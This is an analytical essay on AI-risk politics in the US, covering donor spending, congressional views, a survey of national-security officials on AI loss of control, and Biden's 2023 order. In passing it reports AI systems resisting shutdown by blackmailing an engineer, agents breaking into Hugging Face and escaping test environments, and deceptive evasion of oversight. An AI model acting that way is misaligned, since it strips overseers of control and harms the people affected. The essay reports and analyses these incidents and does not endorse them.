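Sacks has much weaker evidence that the money changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what the donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, so if the donors did spend $1 billion to make Americans afraid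 of extinction, it achieved little.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives a later and larger estimate. It says a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention and animal welfare, so a total for its donors' giving would be a poor measure of what they spend on AI. The complaint about "AI doomerism" in the same article comes from the head of Build American AI, which is part of the industry's own political network.

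### Scholarly critics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, criticize both the people building AI and those who fear it. In a 2024 article, they argue that both groups draw on the same family of ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and that these have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both make AGI seem like the most important project in the world, which draws attention away from exploited workers, biased systems and concentrated power. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build tools with defined uses.

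The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports the claim that hope and fear about advanced AI have gone together. The eugenics argument is less relevant to whether the premises are true, since a forecast with objectionable intellectual origins can still be correct. The argument about testing is stronger, and many safety researchers would agree with it.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how the community forms its beliefs. They describe overlapping groups that have merged into one, with its own ways of producing knowledge: web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. These activities support one another. A student might find the argument on a forum, take advice to work on it, win a prize for an essay about it and later review other people's applications. This doesn't require bad faith, but it means that an idea can gain authority inside the community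 without its proponents ever having to persuade a hostile reviewer.

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, might have served as such reviewers. However, AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields, and the links between the two are fragile. Field found that many machine-learning experts barely know the central concepts of AI safety, which suggests that the field has similarly weak ties to the rest of computer science.

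### The money on the other side

People who want fewer restrictions on AI are also well funded. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That total covered all their lobbying, not just AI. By comparison, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organization. By 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against strict rules for advanced AI, joined by Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch.

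In 2025 this side turned to elections through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts). Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* finds that the AI industry uses tactics and staff from the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign in Washington.

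Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. One of the network's funds spent more than $4.4 million against him, according to *The Influence Machine*. The advertisements attacked Bores less over AI policy than for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, although a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, was one of the network's backers. The network apparently aimed to make an example of Bores, whether or not he lost.

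Allies of the president planned a separate fund through Innovation Council Action, which is backed by Sacks. It intended to spend at least $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections and to score politicians on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump’s AI Agenda* (2026). Sacks also kept some influence inside the administration after leaving his post, Fortune (2026) reported in May.

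Many of these donors would make money from lighter regulation, which gives them a more direct financial motive than most AI safety donors have, although the safety donors Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Donors with a financial motive can still be sincere. Sacks may well believe that regulation would give China the lead, and Moskovitz may believe that reckless development could kill people.

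### Did the money buy the belief?

The founders of these communities held their beliefs before the money arrived. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion half a century before Open Philanthropy existed, and Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before its large grants. Tallinn read the arguments and then donated. The major donors seem to have been persuaded of the view before they paid to spread it.

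Money can still change what a field believes without changing any individual's mind. If donors mainly support people who take the risk seriously, those people can spend years improving their arguments, while skeptics have to answer them in their spare time. The skeptics move into other work, and the remaining experts increasingly agree. This would help explain why summit guests gave a median risk estimate of 25% and ordinary AI researchers 5%, though people who already think the risk is that high are also the most likely to choose to work on it.

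Safety funding is a poor explanation for the 5%, because most researchers who publish at the leading conferences don't depend on AI safety grants. Effective altruist donors have supported AI Impacts, but the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the MIT study, whose experts were also worried.

It is harder to tell whether funded staff changed any politician's beliefs. Senators who already care about AI are more likely to want a fellow who understands it, so we would expect to find fellows in the offices of Schumer's three allies even if the fellows had no influence. Stronger evidence would be that those senators changed their positions after the fellows arrived, while similar senators who wanted a fellow but didn't get one kept theirs. Campaigners such as ControlAI, who brief politicians directly, leave a clearer record of who heard the argument and what they did next.

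The safety donors' money has mostly bought access by providing staff and analysis to offices that wanted them. The industry's political funds make it risky for legislators to act on their beliefs. *The Influence Machine* relays claims from people who work on AI policy in Washington that advisers are telling members of Congress to avoid taking positions in favor of AI safety. If that is right, some legislators may accept the argument about the risk but stay silent because they fear the industry's advertisements.

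## How far members of the US Congress hold the premises

Few of the 535 voting members of Congress have said whether they think AI could escape human control. The most complete count of those who have is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post from January 2026.

Its author spent a few hundred dollars having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The instructions for the risk score specified a danger to humanity, not only to the United States, so that fear of losing to China wouldn't count.

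Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members. Of the rest, only about 20 seemed to take AGI seriously. The post names 21 and describes what each is concerned about, which allows a recount:

| Main concern | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans | Total | Share of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, at least to some extent | 10 | 4 | 14 | 2.6% |
| Only or mostly the race against China | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.3% |
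| All who take AGI seriously | 11 | 10 | 21 | 3.9% |

The two parties are about equally likely to take AGI seriously, but they draw different conclusions from it. The post's scores also show no partisan split over AGI, but the members who score as most worried about existential risk are mostly Democrats.

Some of the 14 have been very direct. Representative Brad Sherman compared advanced AI to the arrival of modern humans, after which the Neanderthals died out. Ted Lieu, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, has said AI could "destroy the world, literally". Debbie Wasserman Schultz said Congress might want to listen to the experts who call AI an existential threat. Don Beyer, who was taking a master's degree in machine learning at 75, said even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. He doesn't have to think catastrophe is likely to hold that position, and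 the chance he named is a fiftieth of Carlsmith's original 5% estimate.

The evidence for other members on the list is thinner. Dan Crenshaw is included because he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2023, which doesn't show that he agrees with him. Senator Mike Rounds worries about criminals using AI to create pandemics, which could happen even if people never lost control of AI. Eric Burlison said only that AI would probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, and many people who don't expect anything like AGI would say the same.

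The method also missed members such as Ritchie Torres, who told a hearing in June 2025 that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. A web search favors members whom journalists often quote, and the author acknowledged that GPT-4o's scores were noisy. One commenter who works in policy warned that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The count is also nearly a year old and predates the escapes from testing environments in the summer of 2026.

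### The 2023 hearings and the China committee

At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, who is now one of the 14, quoted Sam Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that the Senate held three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" during the Congress of 2023 and 2024, all under Chuck Schumer's leadership. The briefings and forums show that the Senate's leaders thought AI was important, but not what senators concluded about it.

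On June 25, 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members' awareness of the issue would have been "unthinkable just months ago". It quoted Dusty Johnson, a Republican, who said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

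This remark reads differently in the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). Johnson went on to say, "Okay. I get it. We have got to win." He then asked whether putting data centers abroad was risky and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. He said safety mattered, but the danger he described was losing to China.

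Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, came much closer to the control premise. She asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She had spent most of her time on budget cuts and infrastructure, which left the witnesses no time to answer, so she asked them to reply in writing. She attributed the claim that superintelligence is an existential threat to a witness, former Pentagon official Mark Beall. Her question is good evidence that she took the possibility seriously, but weaker evidence that she thought it likely.

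Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip that he said showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army". He said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe, and that he was writing a bill to require AGI to be "aligned with human values". Nobody knows how to meet that requirement, so a strict version would amount to a ban. But in the same speech he warned that China was trying to dominate AGI and would use it to suppress Americans.

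Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was the only member to raise the central idea behind the speed premise. He said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". When he asked where the red line was, Beall answered that the danger starts when a system can build its own successors. Moran "absolutely" agreed, and then said that America had to win the race.

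Neal Dunn, another Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told him not to worry, because companies publish such research. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better".

At least four of the 16 members present raised the possibility of AI acting against its makers' wishes. That is a high proportion for Congress, although these members had chosen to attend a hearing on AI. Most of the discussion was about beating China, which the blogger thezvi complained about in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Most of the members who worried about controlling AI also worried about China, and saw no need to choose between the two concerns.

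### Anxiety without a theory

By April 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company let only selected customers use it. On April 16, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone there believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

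Crane's question shows that the catastrophe premise had reached members with no particular connection to the AI safety community. But according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), the rest of the discussion covered a wide range of other topics. Members asked about pornographic deepfakes, energy use, and federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had decided this was immoral. He was worried about controlling an AI that was too scrupulous. Burlison, one of the 21, compared a company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

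Dave Min, a California Democrat, warned the roundtable that without early action "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". Two months later, a journalist at the Washington news site NOTUS listed Min among the members critical of AI. Min responded with a milder statement, in which he praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety, and the journalist moved him to the "mixed" group.

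NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted more than 250 members by hand, based on their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. The journalist then emailed every member to check the label. Anxious aides to Democrats called and wrote to say that "critical" was too simple, and a dozen Democrats were moved out of that category. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive.

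This is a better guide to how members would vote on regulation than to what they believe about superintelligence. A Democrat who objects to data centers raising electricity bills counts as critical, and a Republican who expects AGI soon and wants America to have it first counts as positive. The aides' reaction is perhaps the most useful finding, because it shows how carefully offices manage what they say about AI. Neither a model nor a journalist can tell from these public statements what members actually believe.

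### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he held a discussion with American and Chinese scientists about what he called AI's "existential threat", despite the Treasury secretary's criticism of him for including the Chinese scientists. In August he wrote to AI companies, reminding them of their promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. His office's *AI Pause Letter* calls it absurd to keep investing in a technology that "nobody can fully understand, predict or control".

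On September 3, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had written safety rules. They announced it five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the bill was not a reaction to his posts. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders cited the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the legislation unveiled on September 23 would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

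*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, is the clearest case of legislators accepting both the control and the catastrophe premises. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". It also covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This second part is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a court might decide that some models already on sale qualify. A member could therefore share Sanders's fear and still vote against the bill because of its wording.

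Sanders's second motive is to keep "Big Tech oligarchs" from deciding humanity's future. He would presumably object to their owning a superintelligence even if they could control it perfectly. But a permanent ban goes well beyond what is needed to meet that objection, since the government could instead tax the companies, break them up or take them over.

He also tried to persuade his colleagues. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that he arranged a bipartisan briefing for September 16, with an hour of remarks from Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Senators would hear the case for the premises from three people who broadly accept it. Those who attend may be interested in the subject, or may go because a colleague asked them to.

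Republican leaders were working on something narrower. Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell" that month, said he was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. In the post that Semafor quotes, he described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Someone who thinks AI will always obey its users would still have good reason to support such a bill, because some of those users might be terrorists.

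### Three bills for frontier AI

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of them and sets no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of months of negotiation with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally signed on to the latest version. LawAI reports that Trahan joined him on an earlier bill because of Mythos's hacking ability. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more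 than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, a threshold that a bad industrial accident can meet. A member who believes only that a model might help someone make a chemical weapon could support the bill without accepting any of the five premises.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Licensing presupposes that some models could be too dangerous to release, either because people would misuse them or because nobody could control them, and Schiff has both dangers in mind. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote that the country was hurtling "towards AGI and the unknown" and that developers were already losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He also wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years but was not sure that everyone in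 Congress had. His bill does less about the concealment premise, because a company could use a model for its own research long before asking for permission to release it.

The SAFE AI Act, from Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, deals with that problem. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm outsiders, which reflects the control premise. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. There would be little reason to give a regulator that power unless AI research by AI might move too fast for people to supervise, so this part of the bill presupposes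 the speed premise.

The bill's sponsors describe it in much more ordinary terms. In the press release for its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points out that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Maloy says that developers should show "they've done their homework". Beyer cites recent incidents and warnings from experts. None of them mentions extinction or superintelligence, so coding only the press release would miss most of what the bill assumes.

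The timetable doesn't fit those assumptions very well. The Commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers before then. But a new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, so the sponsors may simply have allowed for how slowly agencies work.

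A smaller proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, concerns only the speed premise. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to track how well AI can develop its own successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to the July letter on pacing from AI company employees. Measuring self-improvement costs little and makes sense even to someone who doubts it will happen, so supporting this bill requires less belief in the premise than supporting a limit would.

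### How many members hold each premise

Combining the January list with these hearings and bills gives a rough count of the members on record for each premise:

| Premise | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | About 24 (4.5%) | The 21 on the January list, plus Torres, Schiff and Casar |
| Speed | About 5 (0.9%) | Moran, from his questions; Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy and Whitesides, from their bills |
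| Concealment | None | The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use comes closest |
| Control | About 15 (2.8%) | Eleven of the 14 on the list who worry about safety, plus Casar, Dunn, Jacobs and Schiff |
| Catastrophe | About 9 (1.7%) | Beyer, Casar, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Sanders, Schiff, Sherman, Tokuda and Wasserman Schultz |

The row for control leaves out Crenshaw and Rounds for the reasons above, and leaves out Senator Chris Murphy because he talks more about jobs and the spiritual effects of AI than about control. The row for catastrophe uses a loose standard for inclusion, since Beyer, Schiff, Tokuda and Wasserman Schultz were largely passing on experts' warnings. The five members in the row for speed accept that AI may soon take over AI research, but none has clearly said that superintelligence could follow within months.

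These figures are probably too low. Many members have said nothing, and some of them may be worried but afraid of the industry's advertisements. Opinion has also moved since January. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that by September members of both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers were losing control of their models. But a member can be concerned about a recent break-in and still think better cybersecurity would solve the problem, so this concern alone doesn't justify adding all of those members to the row for control.

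Fifteen members have said they accept the control premise. Even if five times as many accept it, that is only 75 people across both chambers, and a bill needs 218 votes to pass a full House. A strong AI bill can therefore pass only if many members vote for it for other reasons, such as concern about hacking or terrorism, or distrust of technology companies. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act may talk about homework because they need those members' votes.

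## What American national-security officials told a survey

Pentagon and intelligence officials rarely say in public what they think about AI escaping human control, and unlike members of Congress, they have no constituents pressing them to. A confidential survey can reveal some of their views. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank, ran one in 2026 that touched on all five premises. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that most respondents expected AGI by 2032 and saw a substantial chance of people losing control of AI, but that a majority put the chance of extinction below 1%.

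### Who answered

The AI Risk Barometer project aimed to learn how security officials weigh the dangers of advanced AI, including loss of control, against its benefits, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025). The project was inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

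The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked respondents to suggest other people (snowball recruitment). Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people completed it, 16 of them in an interview. The survey had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150.

About 87% of the respondents were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. The other 13% were mostly academics, technologists and other outside experts. Among those with government service, 47% had worked at the Defense Department, 36% at the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies.

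This was a convenience sample, and 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. But the foreword, by retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describes the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". Sample size can't ensure that, because inviting more people through the same networks would only have given a more precise estimate of those networks' views.

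Respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national-security community underestimates how fast AI is progressing. One wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI", and most thought it paid too little attention to loss of control. If they are right about their colleagues, this sample gave earlier dates and higher risk estimates than the wider community would have.

The Future of Life Institute funded the project and launched its petition to prohibit superintelligence eight days after the two organizations announced it. The funder presumably wants to show that officials are worried. The Institute for Security and Technology says its funders don't determine its conclusions, and two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specializes in surveys of this kind. The published figures are also detailed enough for readers to check how the Institute for Security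 and Technology presented them, and in several places it overstated them.

### When they expect AGI and superintelligence

The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the dates by which they thought such a system had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The median date for a 50% chance was 2032, and 80% of respondents gave a date of 2035 or earlier for that chance. The median date for a 90% chance was 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page.

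AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033, so these security experts hardly differ on the arrival premise from the community that has worried about advanced AI longest. The exact year shouldn't be given much weight, though, because seventeen respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 50% date later than their 90% date. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept only the middle date from those answers.

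The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains, was 2038. The median gap between the two milestones was five years. Twenty respondents said superintelligence would never happen, and it is not clear whether the median includes them.

The same uncertainty affects the finding that 81% expected superintelligence within ten years of AGI. That figure probably leaves out the 20 respondents who said never, because if it included them, almost nobody could have expected a gap longer than ten years. If it does leave them out, and everyone else gave a date, about two-thirds of all respondents expected superintelligence within ten years of AGI.

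Five years is at the slow end of the speed premise and much slower than the single year in *AI 2027*, but still much faster than the typical AI researcher expected in 2023. The survey's dates also don't show what respondents thought would cause the leap. Someone who expects superintelligence to come from bigger data centers and steady human research could give the same dates as someone who expects an intelligence explosion.

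### Whether anyone would see it coming

Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and the same share were skeptical. Only 5% were very confident.

Shanahan and Reiner write in the foreword that the experts disagree about whether anyone would notice a loss of control in time, but the survey question was about the arrival of AGI. A respondent might expect AGI to arrive without warning and still think any loss of control would be obvious, or the other way round.

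Respondents could also doubt that there will be reliable signs without believing the concealment premise, because experts with full access to a company's data could still disagree about what it meant, as they did over METR's assessment of Anthropic. Many respondents considered a surprise possible, but their answers don't show that they expected anyone to hide a superintelligence.

In written comments, several officials said that the government has no independent way to test advanced AI and has to accept what companies tell it. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, treated this as one of the survey's key findings. A government that depends on companies for this information could miss a leap in capability even if nobody tried to hide it.

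### Losing control without a catastrophe

The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. But 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported for the news site Nextgov in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*.

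The institute's own summaries are less accurate. Its web page states that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which misreports the median probability as a share of respondents. If every respondent had answered 33%, the median would be 33%, but none of them would have expected the scenario to occur.

The report doesn't give the share of respondents who thought loss of control more likely than not, but that share must be between about 25% and 50%, because about a quarter answered 75% or higher and no more than half answered above 33%. The web page's figure of 33% could be right by coincidence, but the published results don't establish it.

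At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years" (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But the median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought this would probably not happen.

It is also unclear what respondents took "outside human control" to mean. The web page adds the words "with no way to regain it", which would make this a question about permanent loss of control. The AI safety leaders gave a median probability of 25% to extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. If the national-security officials were thinking of permanent loss of control, they considered a disaster of that kind more likely than that within only ten years. That would be remarkable, and a simpler explanation is that many of them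 had something milder in mind. Some comments described people gradually losing oversight as they hand over tasks and lose the skills to do them. In a separate question, 39% ranked people gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats to national security.

The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. Only 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, and 40% put it at 5% or higher. By comparison, 87% gave loss of control at least a 10% chance, though that question covered a longer period. These figures suggest that at least six in ten respondents put the chance of loss of control at 10% or more but the chance of catastrophe below 10%. Most of them apparently think people could lose control of AI in some sense and avoid mass death.

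The officials were even less worried about extinction, and a majority put its chance below 1% over the next 50 years. No AI safety leader in the February survey answered below 5%, although their question also covered permanent disempowerment. The two groups agree about when AGI will arrive but seem to disagree a great deal about how likely it is to lead to catastrophe.

Only the 42 people who chose to answer the cybersecurity section saw a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. In response, 28% were somewhat confident, none were highly confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on implementation. The discussion of key findings presents these results as the view of respondents in general.

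### The threat they put first

Respondents were more worried about people using AI against the United States than about AI acting on its own. When they ranked the top three threats, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation.

A respondent who gave a 10% chance of 10 million deaths may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic in which AI did exactly what a terrorist asked. Of the 25 people who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 33% said AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of bioweapons, and another 37% expected it to within two to three years. At the launch, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave figures that add up to 103%, saying that 70% thought AI was already increasing the risk and 33% thought it soon would.

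The survey therefore can't show how many respondents hold the catastrophe premise, which concerns what could follow from losing control. That would have required separate questions about misuse and loss of control.

### The 61% headline

The institute's press release opened with the finding that 61% of national-security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate.

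The 61% figure combines answers to two questions. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe before 2050, and gave the highest chance they thought society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains the country would get from leading in AI. They chose a range for each, and 56 of them gave a definite answer to both. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range, and 22 in a lower one. The first two groups, 34 of the 56 people, make up the 61%.

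Only 45% of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit. The report wrongly calls this group "most experts" in an appendix chart heading, and makes the same mistake in its discussion of key findings. Nine people chose the same range for both, so their answers don't show whether they think the risk is above or below their limit. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% may have chosen the same ranges as someone who thinks it is 4% and would accept 2%.

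The other 55 respondents gave no definite answer to at least one question. Nobody knows how they would have answered, but it is possible to calculate the lowest and highest shares that their answers could have produced. If *k* of the *n* people who answered agree, and the whole group has *N* people, then:

lowest share = *k*/*N*

highest share = (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*

The share would be lowest if everyone who didn't answer had disagreed, and highest if they had all agreed. For all 111 respondents, that gives a range from 31% (34/111) to 80% (89/111). The table uses the same method for everyone the institute invited.

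| Group | People | Risk at or above their limit | Risk above their limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a definite answer to both questions | 56 | 61% | 45% |
| Completed the survey | 111 | 31% to 80% | 23% to 72% |
| Received an invitation | 350 | 10% to 94% | 7% to 91% |

The true shares are unlikely to be at either extreme, but any number in between requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Quoting 61% for the whole group assumes that they would have answered like those who did.

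There is some reason to doubt this. On the question about acceptable risk, 24% (about 27 people if all 111 answered) said they were too uncertain to name a limit, so they can't have put the risk at or above one. That lowers the highest possible share from 80% to 56%, and a bare majority of the 111 would then require 22 of the other 28 to agree.

The headline figure of 61% also depends on how much risk respondents would accept. The most common limit was below 1%, chosen by 35% of respondents, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Someone with a limit below 1% who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2% counts towards the 61%, but someone who puts it at 15% and would accept 20% does not.

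Respondents were fairly evenly divided on how to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, with 38% choosing a balance, 32% favoring safety and 29% favoring speed. The gap between safety and speed is about three people. Some respondents may think the risk is too high but doubt that an American slowdown would reduce it, since China might carry on. Only 10% would give priority to systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the frontier companies are trying to build.

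### What a random sample would add

The institute reached respondents through its contacts, so standard margins of error don't apply, and there is no formula for how far these respondents differ from other national-security officials. Even if the 111 respondents had been a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The headline figure of 61% is based on only 56 people, so its margin would be about 13 points, giving a range of 48% to 74%.

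To survey a random sample, researchers would need a list of officials, such as everyone above a certain rank at the Defense and State departments, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. They would then have to choose people at random and persuade most of them to answer. This would be difficult, because intelligence agencies don't publish staff lists. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey, said at the launch that her organization had found this group very hard to reach. The government could run such a survey much more easily.

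A survey of officials outside AI policy would show how many of them expect AGI by 2035 and how many have no opinion. Reporting current and former officials' answers separately would also help, since only current officials can act on their views from inside the government. Repeating the questions would show whether opinion has changed since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, six days after the survey closed. Tkeshelashvili told the Institute for Security and Technology that she was sure the later incidents would have influenced the results.

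If everyone answered the question about control, about 97 of the 111 respondents gave loss of control at least a 10% chance within ten years. About 97 had also served in government, so at least 83 people must be in both groups. Even without a random sample, this is enough to show that the control premise has reached experienced people across the national-security agencies, whatever share of their colleagues agree.

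The Pentagon has not adopted these officials' views as policy. Its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

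## The White House from 2023 to 2026

The Pentagon was following White House policy when it put speed ahead of alignment in January 2026. President Joe Biden had signed an order that treated AI's escape from human control as a national-security risk, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. By the summer of 2026 the policy had changed again, and Trump's officials were restricting AI models, though not necessarily for Biden's reasons.

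### Biden's order and Buchanan's forecast

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, included the control premise in its definitions. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

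Paul Scharre called all three dangers "somewhat speculative" in notes that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published three days later. But he thought the best existing models showed early signs of them.

Companies developing such models had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Until official testing guidance was ready, they had to report the results of any tests they had run for several dangers. One was "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", which mainly worries people who think an AI might escape its operators' control.

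The order also set temporary reporting thresholds. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report the cluster. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in about twelve days, so in principle the government would have known where anyone could train a covered model quickly.

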